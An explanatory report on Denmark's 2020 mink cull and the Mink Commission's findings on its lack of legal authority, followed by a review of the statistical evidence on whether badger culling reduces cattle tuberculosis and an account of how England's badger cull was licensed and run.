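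The committee met by video for 44 minutes. Frederiksen acknowledged that the papers were late, asked the ministers to raise whatever the others needed to know, and went ahead without pausing for them to read. Nobody took official minutes, so the record consists of testimony, text messages and Heunicke's handwritten notes, which he gave to the Commission a year later.

Much of the discussion was about the breeding animals, which the industry wanted to keep. The health ministry considered millions of surviving mink incompatible with SSI's assessment. Frederiksen testified that she asked three or four times whether all the mink really had to die, and other witnesses remembered her asking. The ministers decided to kill every mink, including the breeding animals, but not to ban mink farming, a combination that neither option had included.

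Nobody at the meeting asked whether a total cull was legal. Frederiksen and Bertelsen both told the Commission that ministers must be able to assume that the responsible ministry has checked the law. This is usually reasonable, since a government could hardly function if it reopened the legal basis of every item on its agenda, but it fails when ministers invent an option during the meeting that nobody has checked. Studsgaard testified that he had not prepared for a total cull. Minkkommissionen found it surprising that nobody raised the question, given how drastic and unprecedented the decision was.

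Bertelsen gave four reasons for the hurry: the risk assessment, the duty to report the mutation to international health bodies, the danger to Danish food exports once the news was out, and the need to inform parliament and the public. Only the first is a reason to kill mink quickly, since the others are mainly reasons to publish the findings quickly, which the government could have done the next day while it drafted a law. Ministers also worried that other countries would judge Denmark by how firmly it acted. According to Heunicke's notes, the finance minister said that the world was watching and that anything less would be hard to explain.

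### From announcement to correction

Officials identified the problem during the almost eighteen hours between the meeting and the press conference. At 10.30 on 4 November the food ministry said there was no authority for the order at a meeting of division heads, none of whom would be at the press conference. The justice ministry responded with a "working thesis" that the authority did exist, but the Commission found no real legal analysis behind it. Shortly before 16.00 the food ministry repeated that there was no authority, and the justice ministry asked for the name of a contact person.

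Frederiksen then announced that Denmark had to kill all its mink. The food minister, Mogens Jensen, offered farmers a speed bonus of 20 kroner (about US$3) per animal if they emptied their sheds within ten days, or five days for herds of under 7,500. The bonus had no legal basis either. Officials had thought of it only two days earlier, and it was a subsidy rather than compensation for a loss.

At eight the next morning Hanne Larsen, the food agency's veterinary director, told the police that nobody had the power to kill mink outside the zones. Later that day the justice ministry agreed, work began on a bill, and Jensen learned of the problem. That was the time to correct the announcement, but the food ministry instead arranged a higher bonus in seven North Jutland municipalities.

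On 6 November every mink farmer in the country received a letter signed by Larsen. Kopenhagen Fur, the farmers' auction house, had asked for clearer instructions because its members were confused. The letter clearly stated that farmers outside the zones had to finish killing all their mink, including breeding animals, by 16 November.

The police also prepared to telephone these farmers, using a script they called an action card. It began with the statement that the government had decided that all mink must die. If a farmer refused to cooperate, the caller was to reply that the farmer would lose the bonus and could expect the authorities to empty the sheds anyway. The authorities had no power to do so, and two of the people who approved the script had attended the meeting where Larsen explained this.

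On 7 November the food ministry contacted the Prime Minister's Office about an urgent bill. A few hours later Jensen and the national police chief, Thorkild Fogde, supported the continuing cull at another press conference without mentioning the law. The media reported the missing legal authority on 8 November. According to the Commission, Frederiksen also first learned of it that day. Jensen approved a press statement saying that the government had judged the matter too urgent to wait for legislation. The Commission found this untrue. Nobody had told the ministers that they had a choice, so they had never weighed urgency against legality.

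On 10 November, the food agency sent farmers outside the zones a correction saying that killing their mink was only a recommendation, and the government promised to obtain the power to require it. Jensen introduced the bill the same day. The government had hoped to rush it through, but that needed the support of three quarters of parliament, and it gave up. Parliament passed the law on 21 December. It retroactively authorised the killing and the bonus, and temporarily banned keeping mink, though zoos could keep up to five.

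A draft of the bill described the total cull as SSI's recommendation. SSI objected that the decision had been political. The record supports this objection, since nobody had asked SSI for solutions.

If the government had gone to parliament first, the breeding animals in zone 3 would probably have lived for at least a few more weeks. During those weeks the alarm over Cluster 5 subsided. Parliament might have approved the cull anyway. It did so in December, when the doubts were public, but by then a vote against the bill could not have saved any mink.

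### How many mink died, and where

Published totals range from about 11 million to 17 million. The table gives the main counts, in millions.

| Period and date of count | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October to 30 November 2020 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.0 | about 15.5 |
| 1 November to end of 2020, counted in October 2021 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| 4 to 16 November 2020, counted in April 2021 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
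| Whole cull, counted in December 2021 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 15.6 |

Most of the differences between the cull totals come from the dates they cover. The lowest total covers less than two weeks, and counts that start in November leave out the October zone cull. The food agency also revised its figures as it checked farmers' declarations, and it excluded about 100,000 mink that died of other causes. The figure of 17 million is an estimate of how many mink were alive before the cull. Minkkommissionen puts that number at 15 to 17 million.

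The figures for each zone are less reliable than the totals, because the December 2021 count lists each farm under its final zone, and a farm could change zones when the virus reached it or arrived nearby. According to the food agency, 3.4 million of the mink listed under zones 1 and 2 died while their farms were still in zone 3. Together with the 4.2 million listed under zone 3, about 7.6 million mink, almost half of the total, died on farms outside the infected areas. Many were fur animals that farmers would have killed that month anyway.

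The usual figure for the unlawful phase is almost 150,000 mink, killed in zone 3 between 6 November and the correction. The daily counts are 38,400 on 6 November, 9,677 on 8 November and 95,753 on 9 November, which total 143,830. This total may be too low if the daily counts also use each farm's final zone.

The same figures show that about 95 per cent of the zone 3 mink came from farms that finished killing after 10 November. Most of these farmers therefore completed the cull after officials had told them in writing that they did not have to. They had practical reasons to finish, since the bonus was still on offer, a compulsory law was on its way, and mink are normally killed for fur in November. They kept the pelts of about 4.0 million of the 4.2 million animals. But the killing of the breeding stock can hardly be called voluntary, since farmers who kept theirs could expect the state to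 pass a law requiring them to kill it.

Farmers also did most of the killing in the other zones. Of the 8.2 million mink whose carcasses were destroyed instead of skinned, farmers killed about 7 million and the authorities about 1.2 million. The government needed the farmers' help to meet its deadline, so what officials told them mattered a great deal.

### What the Mink Commission found

Parliament instructed the Commission not to consider whether the cull was necessary or appropriate on health or veterinary grounds. The Commission therefore did not rule on whether killing the mink was proportionate, so neither supporters nor opponents of the cull can cite its findings on that question.

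Some press coverage blurred this. The Independent's *Commission report blasts decision to cull all Denmark's mink* (2022), an agency story, presented the findings as harsh criticism of the decision to kill millions of healthy animals. Bloomberg's *Danish Premier ‘Grossly Misled’ the Public on Mink Culling, Probe Finds* (2022) applied the words "objectively grossly misleading" to the order itself. The Commission used those words for what ministers told the public on 4 November, because the announcement implied the government had authority to kill all the mink and pay the bonus.

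The announcement's legal status depended on whom it addressed. For the food agency and the police, it amounted to an instruction to start killing mink, and the Commission called that instruction clearly unlawful and legally void. For the farmers, it was a very strong appeal, though not formally an order. Because it came with a promise of money and the prospect that the authorities would do the killing if farmers did not, the Commission thought it understandable that farmers took it as an order. The Commission judged the letter of 6 November more severely because it was a command or something very close to one.

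The Commission found that on 4 November neither Frederiksen nor Jensen knew that the order lacked legal authority or intended to mislead anyone. Jensen found out on Thursday 5 November, but on 11 November he told a parliamentary committee that he had found out "at the weekend". The Commission concluded that he had given parliament incorrect information.

The commission's finding does not clear Frederiksen of legal liability, because by law a commission of this kind cannot judge the liability of ministers. It therefore did not assess whether her ignorance was grossly negligent. Some evidence was also missing, because Frederiksen and several of her advisers had set their phones to delete text messages after 30 days, and the police tried and failed to recover them. The surviving evidence does not contradict her account, and the officials who knew about the problem mostly agree that they never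 told her.

### Officials, ministers and the election

The Commission identified ten officials whose conduct was serious enough for the state to pursue. In August 2022 Bertelsen received a warning, and Johan Legarth, the head of the justice ministry, received a reprimand. The government relieved Fogde and Studsgaard of their duties pending formal disciplinary inquiries. The other six, including Binderup and Larsen, received warnings. Studsgaard then took a job with a local council, which ended his case because he no longer worked for the state.

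By November 2023, after a more detailed legal inquiry, the state had withdrawn its criticism of most of the officials. The withdrawals concern individual responsibility and do not make the order lawful. The Commission was not a court, and Danish law requires such bodies to word their conclusions cautiously because nobody has tested the evidence in an adversarial trial. It also could not annul a decision, whereas judges annulled a Welsh order to cull badgers.

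It was up to parliament to judge the ministers. Under the procedure in Folketinget's *Beretning om Minkkommissionens beretning* (2022), parliament's scrutiny committee recommends what should follow from an inquiry, including any action against ministers. The right-wing parties wanted independent lawyers to assess whether Frederiksen or Jensen had broken the law on ministerial responsibility, but two of the parties that supported the government refused, so there was no majority. New Right, a small opposition party, raised money for its own assessment, and its lawyers expected an impeachment court to convict both ministers of gross negligence. That opinion deserves some suspicion because the ministers' opponents paid for it, but no official body has decided whether the ministers broke the law.

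Jensen resigned on 18 November 2020, after all three parties that kept the government in power had lost confidence in him. In July 2022, days after the Commission reported, one of those parties, the Social Liberals, threatened to bring down the government unless Frederiksen called an early election. She called it for 1 November, and her Social Democrats emerged stronger.

### Graves, compensation and the end of the ban

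Farmers and officials killed 13.5 million mink between 5 and 19 November, more than processing plants could handle, so the authorities buried millions of them in mass graves on military land near Holstebro and Karup in Jutland. As the bodies rotted, gas built up inside them and pushed some back out of the ground. The graves also threatened to pollute drinking water. Peter Pagh, a professor of environmental law, argued that the burials had no legal basis either, but the food ministry denied this.

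On 21 December, the day parliament passed the mink law, it was decided to dig up the buried animals. From May 2021 workers exhumed nearly four million carcasses and sent them to 13 incineration plants. The first cost estimate was 80 million kroner, but the food ministry asked for 150 million. A separate legal investigation found that the authorities had made mistakes with the burials but could not attribute them to any individual.

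Compensation cost far more than officials first estimated. In the papers for the 3 November meeting, they put the cost of closing the industry at about 2.4 billion kroner for the animals and another 200 million for farmers' running costs. By 2022, estimates of the total damage had reached 20 billion kroner, or about US$3 billion. That is roughly 1,300 kroner for each mink killed, and eight times the value of the industry's output in 2019. The early figure covered little beyond the animals, but the cull had in practice closed the farms. Many of those farms were already in financial trouble, with the average herd losing 700,000 kroner in 2019.

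The state originally planned to finish paying the farmers by 2024. According to later assessments, some will not be paid until 2027, more than six years after their mink were culled.

Parliament extended the temporary ban once, and it expired on 31 December 2022. Danes have been allowed to breed mink since then, but nearly all the farmers had already given up. The food ministry had correctly warned that killing the breeding animals would be fatal for the industry, but Bertelsen had removed the warning from the ministers' papers.

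## Does killing badgers reduce tuberculosis in cattle?

Killing badgers probably reduces tuberculosis (TB) in cattle within the culled area. But the best experiment on the question measured a reduction of less than a fifth and found more TB on the land just outside. Statisticians still disagree about whether that reduction was real. Cattle TB has fallen much further in the areas culled since 2013, but vets there also began using a more sensitive test on cattle, and nobody can say how much of the fall each measure caused.

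The British government ran a field experiment, the Randomised Badger Culling Trial, from 1998 to 2005. It provided far more evidence than the nine blood samples behind SSI's warning about vaccines.

Researchers measure the effect of culling in herd breakdowns, which occur when a herd loses its official TB-free status because vets have found or suspect infection. A breakdown is confirmed if a slaughtered animal has the typical lesions of TB or a laboratory grows the bacterium from it. It is unconfirmed if an animal reacts to the skin test but neither lesions nor the bacterium is found.

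### How the trial worked

In 1997, after two decades of badger culling in various forms, a review chaired by the zoologist John Krebs recommended a large experiment. The experiment was meant to establish whether badgers infect cattle and whether culling badgers reduces the disease, according to *Bovine TB strategy review update* (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, 2025), an independent panel's report to the government.

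The trial's scientists chose thirty areas of about 100 km² each, all in parts of England with a lot of cattle TB, and grouped them into ten sets of three, called triplets. They surveyed every area for badgers and then assigned the three areas in each triplet at random:

- **Proactive culling.** Teams killed badgers across all the land they could get access to, and came back about once a year.
- **Reactive culling.** Teams killed badgers only on or near farms where cattle had recently had TB.
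- **No culling.** Teams surveyed the badgers and left them alone.

Random assignment matters because governments normally cull where the disease is worst, and places that have had a few unusually bad years tend to improve even without a cull. Grouping the areas into triplets gave each culled area a comparison area with similar conditions.

Teams caught the badgers in cage traps and shot them with pistols, according to *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling on Cattle*. They finished the first proactive culls between December 1998 and December 2002, with delays from the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. They stopped culling in October 2005, so the main results cover nearly seven years in some triplets and less than three in others.

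### Why the reactive culls stopped

In 2003 an interim analysis found a higher risk of confirmed breakdowns where teams had culled reactively than where they had not culled, and the government suspended reactive culling. Later analyses compare only proactive culling with no culling.

The usual explanation is the perturbation effect. Badgers live in groups that hold territories. When a cull removes some of them, the survivors range more widely and meet badgers and cattle they would otherwise have avoided. A small cull can therefore increase transmission, even though thinning out a population normally reduces contact between its members. *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling* cites follow-up studies estimating that badgers ranged more widely, mixed more and had more infection after culling, and that more cattle herds were within reach of each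 infected badger.

*Bovine tuberculosis model validation against a field study of badger vaccination* (Smith and Budgey, 2025) reports that badgers in a Northern Irish field study did not change their behaviour as the perturbation hypothesis predicts. But the teams killed only badgers that tested positive and vaccinated the rest, so they removed far fewer animals than an ordinary cull does. The result is stronger evidence for selective culling than against perturbation in general.

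### What the trial found

In the trial's main results, published in 2006, areas with proactive culling had 19 per cent fewer confirmed breakdowns than areas without culling. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, ran from 6 to 29 per cent. On land up to 2 km outside the culled areas, there were 29 per cent more confirmed breakdowns than on the land around the unculled areas, with an interval from 6 to 57 per cent.

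The Independent Scientific Group, which oversaw the trial, delivered its final report in 2007. *Randomised Badger Culling Trial: Impact based on more extensive data* (2016) summarises its findings that reactive culling was harmful overall and that proactive culling brought "very modest overall benefits" but increased disease in the surrounding land. The group advised that culling could make no meaningful contribution to controlling cattle TB in Britain, and the government of the day decided not to cull.

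A 19 per cent fall in breakdowns inside a cull area can be outweighed by a rise in the surrounding ring, which covers nearly as much land. A circular cull area of 100 km² has a radius of 5.6 km, and a ring 2 km wide around it covers another 83 km². Suppose there would be one breakdown per square kilometre without culling. Using the trial's unrounded figures, culling would prevent 18.7 of the 100 breakdowns inside the circle and add 28.8 per cent to the 83 in the ring, which is about 24. The district would have about five more breakdowns than it would without culling.

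The actual counts favour culling slightly more, because the neighbouring land had fewer breakdowns to begin with. The unculled trial areas had 478 confirmed breakdowns, and the land around them had 263. At the same percentages, culling would prevent about 89 breakdowns and cause about 76, a net reduction of about 14 out of 741, or just under 2 per cent. The interval for the ring is so wide that the true balance could easily have been a clear gain or a clear loss.

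Larger culls have less edge for their size. The ring around a circle of 1,000 km² is 24 per cent of the circle's area, compared with 83 per cent for a circle of 100 km². If breakdowns are evenly spread and the trial's percentages hold, a circular cull of about 155 km² would prevent as many breakdowns inside the circle as it caused in the ring. That is close to the minimum of 150 km² that the government at first required for culls after 2013.

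The balance of effects also improves with time. According to Godfray and colleagues, the increase outside the culled areas occurred in the first two years, while the reduction inside lasted for two or three years after the culling stopped. *A simulation model to predict the most efficient way to utilise operational resources for badger vaccination* notes that cattle TB was back near its old level within about five years of the last cull, though badgers may not have been the reason.

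### The dispute over herd numbers

A group led by the veterinary epidemiologist Paul Torgerson reanalysed the data from the trial, which had cost about £49 million, and concluded that there was not enough evidence that proactive culling had any effect (Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues, 2024, *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*).

Much of the dispute is about how to allow for the number of cattle herds in each area, which ranged from 63 to 245. In one triplet, the culled area had 72 confirmed breakdowns among 245 herds, and the unculled area had 40 among 131. The culled area therefore had more breakdowns in total but slightly fewer per 100 herds, 29 compared with 31.

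The 2006 analysis used a regression model in which the expected number of breakdowns is proportional to the number of herds raised to some power, θ. If θ is 1, doubling the herds doubles the breakdowns, and if θ is 0, the number of herds makes no difference. The trial's scientists estimated θ from the data as 0.05, so doubling the herds adds only 3 or 4 per cent to the breakdowns. Torgerson and colleagues call this implausible. When they set θ to 1 and kept the rest of the model, the estimated reduction fell from 18.7 to 13.6 per cent. The interval ran from a 31 per cent reduction to an 8.5 per cent increase, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

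This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the 2006 model also included the number of confirmed breakdowns in each area during the three years before culling. Suppose two areas each had 30 such breakdowns, but the first had 100 herds and the second had 200. The second area had half as many breakdowns per herd. If those rates persist, the two areas will again have about the same number of breakdowns. A θ close to 0 is therefore reasonable once a model includes the earlier breakdowns.

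The reanalysis estimated a reduction of 13.6 per cent, which is not far from the original 18.7, and its interval includes both the original estimate and no effect. Torgerson and colleagues also ran their model with a different allowance for the way breakdowns cluster, and got an interval of 0.3 to 25 per cent, which is just significant. The result is fragile because it depends on such choices, but the reanalysis does not show an "absence of effects".

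Their other main objection is overfitting. A model with many adjustable parameters can match a small set of data closely by fitting chance variation. The 2006 model had 13 parameters for only 20 areas, nine of them to distinguish the triplets. Statisticians often compare models with a score called AICc, where lower is better. A close fit lowers the score and extra parameters raise it, especially when data are scarce. The 2006 model scores 203, compared with 177 for a model with no explanatory variables and 154 for the best of the comparable models without a culling effect.

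*An extensive re-evaluation* (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024) defends the original result. Donnelly had led the 2006 analysis. The paper notes that the trial's scientists settled on their analysis before they had the cattle data and that an independent statistician audited it. The scientists are therefore unlikely to have chosen the model because it favoured culling, but it could still be a poor model.

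Mills and colleagues also rejected AICc as a measure of how well a model predicts and preferred a related score, BIC. In a reply, *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) point out that BIC barely separates the two sides' models, at 155.2 and 155.5. They also tested the models by leaving out one area at a time and predicting its breakdowns from the other 19. The 2006 model was typically off by about 10 breakdowns, their own simpler model by about 9, and a model with no explanatory variables by about 17. The 2006 model's AICc score therefore seems to understate how well it predicts.

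The simpler models do well partly because they drop the triplets. This is a serious drawback, since the trial used the triplets to compare like with like. But 20 areas were too few for a precise estimate once the analysis had allowed for ten different localities.

Torgerson and colleagues have a better argument about which breakdowns to count. The 19 per cent figure applies only to confirmed breakdowns. With unconfirmed ones included, neither the 2006 analysis nor any later one finds an effect inside the culled areas. Healthy cattle very rarely test positive on the skin test, so most herds with unconfirmed breakdowns were probably infected. Routine meat inspection finds only about 46 per cent of infected animals, and even a detailed post-mortem finds only 76 per cent, so a failure to confirm TB is weak evidence that a herd was free of it. But the number of unconfirmed breakdowns may depend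 on how intensively vets test as well as on how much disease there is, which is a reason to leave them out. Godfray and colleagues call for more research on which count to use.

The increase outside the culled areas is open to the same doubts as the reduction inside them. Mills and colleagues found high probabilities that culling had increased confirmed breakdowns in neighbouring areas. When Torgerson and colleagues assumed that breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of herds and the time at risk, the estimated increase fell from 29 to 10 per cent and was no longer significant. They also reported errors in five of the eight Bayesian models (which give a probability for each possible size of effect) in each part of *An extensive re-evaluation*. Correcting one of these cut the estimated increase on neighbouring land from 27 to 10 per cent. Opponents of culling therefore cannot easily cite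 Torgerson and colleagues' reanalysis and also argue that culling spreads the disease.

### The 2025 review and the replies to it

In September 2025, Godfray and colleagues published an update to the review they had written for the government in 2018. Donnelly had been the statistician for the 2018 review, but she asked to stand down and Bernard Silverman replaced her. The panel agreed with Torgerson and colleagues that an analysis should use rates of disease instead of raw counts, and argued that the natural way to do this is to model the odds that a herd has a TB breakdown.

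1. The panel treated each herd as either having a confirmed breakdown during the trial or not.
2. It compared the odds of a breakdown in each area with the odds in the same area during the three years before culling.
3. It estimated how much culling changed those odds, after allowing for differences between triplets. Culling multiplied them by about 0.75.
4. It converted the odds back into a percentage. In the unculled areas there were 37.7 confirmed breakdowns per 100 herds. Multiplying the odds by 0.75 lowers this to 31.1, a reduction of about 17 per cent.

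The interval ran from 3 to 30 per cent. If culling did nothing, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about four times in a hundred, compared with once in two hundred for the 2006 result. The panel therefore called the evidence weaker than the first analyses had suggested, though it still favoured some effect. The method is limited because its yes-or-no model does not account for herds that break down more than once in seven years.

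| Analysis of confirmed breakdowns | Treatment of herd numbers | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial scientists, 2006 | Effect estimated from the data | 18.7% | 6.2% to 29.5% |
| Torgerson and colleagues | Breakdowns assumed proportional to herds | 13.6% | −8.5% to 31.4% |
| Godfray and colleagues | Odds of a breakdown per herd | 17.5% | 3.1% to 30.3% |

The three estimates are much closer together than the public argument suggests. The analysts disagree mainly about how uncertain they are.

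Within weeks, the campaign group Protect the Wild claimed in *Badger Cull Godfray chaos Sept 25* (2025) that the panel had printed the wrong model scores and that the correct ones favoured models without culling. The panel had made a copying error in one line of its published code, which it corrected on 19 September. The corrected AICc scores are almost tied, at 173.6 for the best model with culling and 173.9 for the same model without it. But the panel calculated these scores without the correction for clustering that it considered necessary when estimating the effect. With that correction, the scores favour the model without culling. The campaigners therefore had a point about the scores, but a preference for the simpler model in such a small trial does not prove that culling had no effect.

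Tom Langton, a co-author of both papers by Torgerson's group, went further that autumn in *Bovine tuberculosis; badgers finally in the clear* (British Wildlife, 2025). He called the trial's analysis invalid, partly because farmers had moved cattle with undetected infections in and out of the trial areas. These movements are a weakness, but random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly between culled and unculled areas, so they are more likely to have hidden a real effect than to have created a false one.

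Mark Brewer, a statistician who reviewed the 2025 paper by Torgerson's group, called for a proper investigation involving all parties to reach an agreed position, according to Vet Times' *Science row erupts over badger cull effectiveness after ‘flawed analysis’* (2025). Godfray and colleagues doubt that reanalysing such an old experiment will reveal much more.

### The culls since 2013

Since 2013, groups of farmers have culled badgers under government licence across most of the high-risk part of England. Nobody chose these areas at random or kept matched areas unculled, so researchers had to find their own comparisons. Godfray and colleagues review the three main comparisons.

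Downs and colleagues (2019) compared culled areas with unculled areas that had similar risk factors for TB. After four years, total breakdowns had fallen by 51 to 62 per cent in the Gloucestershire cull area and by 26 to 36 per cent in the Somerset one, relative to the comparison areas. Confirmed breakdowns fell by more. After two years, the fall in total breakdowns was not yet significant in either county. Results from Dorset, which had only two years of data, were inconclusive.

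Unlike the trial, Downs and colleagues found no increase in breakdowns on the land surrounding the culls. Breakdowns fell around the Gloucestershire cull and did not change significantly around the Somerset one. Either these culls did not disturb badgers in the same way, or other measures on the surrounding farms offset the effect, or the perturbation effect was never as large as the trial suggested.

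Langton and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. For each year from 2013 to 2019, they compared average TB rates in the culled and unculled parts of the high-risk area and found no significant difference. This method is weak because areas kept moving from the unculled group to the culled group. Suppose culling cuts one area's rate from 24 breakdowns per 100 herds to 12 over four years, and then a second area with a rate of 24 starts culling. The culled group's average rises to 18, and the unculled group's average falls because it has lost one of its worst areas. The comparison can then show no benefit even if culling reduced TB everywhere it had time to work.

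Langton and colleagues also plotted confirmed breakdowns in ten counties and argued that they fell in much the same way regardless of when or how much each county culled. They attributed the fall to better testing and control of cattle. This explanation is plausible, but they judged the similarity by eye, and the county figures vary too much for that to settle the question.

Birch and colleagues (2024) studied all 52 areas licensed up to 2020, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a culled district goes from 20 breakdowns per 100 herds to 10, while an unculled district goes from 16 to 12. The culled district improved by 10 and the unculled one by 4, so the estimated effect of whatever changed only in the culled district is 6. The districts can start at different levels, but the estimate is right only if they would otherwise have improved by the same amount. If the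 culled district would have improved faster anyway, the estimate is too high. Birch and colleagues used a version adapted to areas that start culling in different years.

They found that confirmed breakdowns fell by 56 per cent (interval 41 to 69 per cent). The largest falls came in the second and third years, and there was no further fall after the fourth. Total breakdowns also fell, by over 40 per cent, whereas the trial had shown no effect on them.

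The 56 per cent is the effect of a package of measures, as Birch and colleagues acknowledge. From 2017, vets had to use the interferon gamma test, a sensitive blood test, on herds with confirmed breakdowns in the culled areas, while its use elsewhere was more discretionary. The standard skin test misses many infected cattle, which stay in the herd and can infect others. Between 2017 and 2021, vets carried out about 339,000 of these blood tests, and about 19,580 cattle that tested positive went to slaughter. Routine skin testing found 18,578 over the same period, so the blood test roughly doubled the number of suspected cattle removed.

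Difference-in-differences removes the influence of anything that changes equally everywhere, such as a national rule on moving cattle. It cannot separate the effects of two measures that begin in the same places at about the same time. In the example above, the two districts' figures would be the same whether culling accounted for all 6 points of the extra improvement, 3 of them, or none. To separate the effects, researchers would need enough districts that used the blood test without culling, or culled without the blood test.

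Breakdowns in Gloucestershire and Somerset had already fallen before the blood test became mandatory. Godfray and colleagues take this, together with the evidence that badgers infect cattle, as a reason to think that culling contributed. That seems right, but the evidence on timing comes from two areas that were not randomly chosen for culling and had very different results. It does not justify crediting culling with most of the 56 per cent.

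The environment department's announcement *Government bid to make England TB-free by 2038, with vaccines for cattle* (Defra, 2026) reports that no badgers were culled in 2026 and that new breakdowns fell by a fifth from the previous twelve months. The disease can evidently keep falling without further culling, at least for a while. A single year cannot show that the earlier culls were useless, because the benefit in the trial continued after culling stopped.

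### What genome sequencing adds

The bacterium's genomes provide separate evidence that badgers infect cattle. Van Tonder and colleagues estimated from this trial's samples that badgers infect cattle about twice as often as cattle infect badgers. Two other studies described by Godfray and colleagues show how much this ratio varies from place to place.

At Woodchester Park in Gloucestershire, where researchers have followed a dense badger population for decades, TB passed from badgers to cattle about ten times as often as the reverse. In County Down in Northern Ireland, however, researchers sequenced 600 samples and found that cattle infected badgers considerably more often than the reverse. They detected no spread from badger to badger. If that is correct, the badgers there are not a reservoir of TB, and the infection should fade among them without a cull once the cattle are clear.

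In County Down, most of the spread was from cow to cow, but that includes spread within a single herd. A badger that infects one cow may start a breakdown in which that cow infects ten others, so badgers can cause a larger share of breakdowns than of infections.

*Epidemic Modelling of Bovine Tuberculosis in Cattle Herds and Badgers in Ireland* (White and Kelly, 2020) gives badgers an even larger role. It fitted several models to data from an Irish culling trial in four farming regions between 1997 and 2002. The best-fitting model had no spread between herds and attributed new infections to badgers. That model probably does not describe England well, because the genomes indicate that movements of infected cattle started many of the local outbreaks there. Evidence from the English trial does support some role for badgers. *Local Cattle and Badger Populations Affect the Risk of Confirmed Tuberculosis*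 reports that herds were more likely to have a confirmed breakdown if the first cull had found more infected badgers near the farm. This is only a correlation, since cattle could also have infected those badgers.

Culling badgers may not reduce TB in cattle even where badgers infect them, because cattle can continue to infect each other after a cull has removed the infection from badgers. Infection in badgers fell during two culls in parts of England where TB is normally rare. In Cumbria, 11 per cent of the badgers killed in 2018 were infected with a strain that had come from Northern Ireland, and by 2020 tests found no infected badgers. On the borders of Lincolnshire, Nottinghamshire and Leicestershire, the infected share fell from 24.5 per cent of the badgers killed in 2020 to 4.3 per cent of those killed in 2024. But cattle TB in the wider district remained high, and in September 2024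 officials began testing herds there every six months.

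## How was England's badger cull run, and why is it ending?

Between 2013 and 2025, contractors working for groups of English farmers killed about 254,000 badgers under government licences. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to end the cull, and the killing stopped in 2026 because the government let the licences run out. Campaigners had failed to stop it in the English courts, although judges had quashed a Welsh cull order in 2010. Scientists who reviewed the evidence for the government in 2025 thought culling had probably helped to reduce TB in cattle, so the decision to stop was mainly political.

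### How farmers got permission

Badgers are common in England, but the law protects them, mostly because people used to dig them out of their setts (burrows) and set dogs on them. The Protection of Badgers Act 1992 makes it an offence to kill, injure or take a badger without a licence, but allows licences to kill badgers for "preventing the spread of disease". Natural England, the government's conservation agency, decided licence applications, following guidance from the environment department, Defra.

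Officials divide England into three areas by the risk of cattle TB. The High Risk Area covers the south-west and much of the west, the Edge Area borders it, and the Low Risk Area is the rest of the country. APHA's *Bovine TB in cattle* (2026), a background paper from the government's animal health agency, describes three types of licence.

| Licence | Where it applied | Length | Culling season |
|---|---|---|---|
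| Intensive | High Risk and Edge Areas | 4 years | About six weeks between late August and early November |
| Supplementary | Areas that had finished at least four years of intensive culling | 2 to 5 years | Usually June to January |
| Low Risk Area | Local outbreaks in the Low Risk Area | 4 years, with a yearly review | About six weeks between late August and early November |

The supplementary licences were meant to stop badger numbers from recovering after the first four years.

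In the High Risk and Edge Areas, farmers proposed where to cull. They formed companies that held the licences, raised the money and hired the contractors. At first each area had to be larger than 150 km², with at least 70 per cent of the land open to the contractors. In 2015 the government cut the minimum size to 100 km² but required 90 per cent of the land to be open to culling or within 200 metres of land that was. Large gaps would have left groups of badgers alive next to culled ones, and the perturbation effect might then have spread TB. The areas ranged from 100 km² to 1,551 km², the largest being in Shropshire.

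Each company also had to kill a minimum number of badgers. According to *Setting the minimum and maximum numbers in badger cull areas in 2025*, the aim was to leave no more than 30 per cent of the starting population. Officials took this target from the randomised trial, whose teams had removed an estimated 70 per cent of badgers on average.

Nobody knew exactly how many badgers lived in an area, so officials estimated the number and revised the estimate as the cull went on. In 2024, 17 of the 18 intensive culls ran past the planned 42 days, and officials raised the minimum number of badgers to be killed. Two of the culls narrowly missed the new minimum, but *Summary of 2024 badger control operations* still counts them as effective because the contractors had covered enough land and put in enough effort.

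Contractors either caught badgers in cages and shot them, as in the trial, or shot them at night while they were roaming freely. The government introduced free shooting, officially "controlled shooting", because trapping is slow and expensive. *Annex A2* (2025) reports that contractors in Hampshire shot 183 free-roaming badgers in 472 shooter-nights in 2024, or one about every two and a half shooter-nights. Catching another 24 in cages took 2,238 trap-nights, or about 93 for each badger.

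### The 2013 pilots and the expert panel

Pilot culls began on 27 August 2013 in west Somerset and west Gloucestershire, a year later than planned. They tested whether free shooting could kill 70 per cent of the badgers in six weeks, and whether it was humane and safe. They did not test whether culling reduced TB in cattle.

In six weeks contractors killed 850 badgers in Somerset and 708 in Gloucestershire. In Somerset they had to trap 490 of the 850 in cages. Both areas fell short of the target, so Natural England granted extra time, and contractors killed another 90 badgers in Somerset and 213 in Gloucestershire. The total was 1,861, although the licences allowed up to 5,094.

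In 2014, the Independent Expert Panel that the government had appointed to assess the pilots estimated that free shooting had removed less than a quarter of the badgers in each area during the six weeks, and that shooting and trapping together had removed less than half. Officials had claimed a 65 per cent reduction in Somerset after the extension. The extra weeks explain only a small part of that difference, and the rest comes from disagreement about how many badgers were there to begin with.

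The panel also judged that free shooting was not humane enough. It wanted fewer than 5 per cent of the badgers that contractors shot at to survive for more than five minutes or escape wounded. It estimated that between 7.4 and 22.8 per cent were still alive after five minutes, so the method failed even at the low end of the range.

The government continued free shooting but dropped the panel, leaving later monitoring to Natural England. The British Veterinary Association had supported trying free shooting but withdrew its support in 2015 and called for cage trapping instead.

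Later results look much better. Natural England's *Annex B* (2026) reports that in 2025 its monitors watched contractors shoot at 15 badgers. Twelve dropped at once, and the other three moved a short distance before further shots killed them. Contractors reported 2,584 shootings in the intensive and Low Risk areas, with 37 misses and three badgers wounded and lost.

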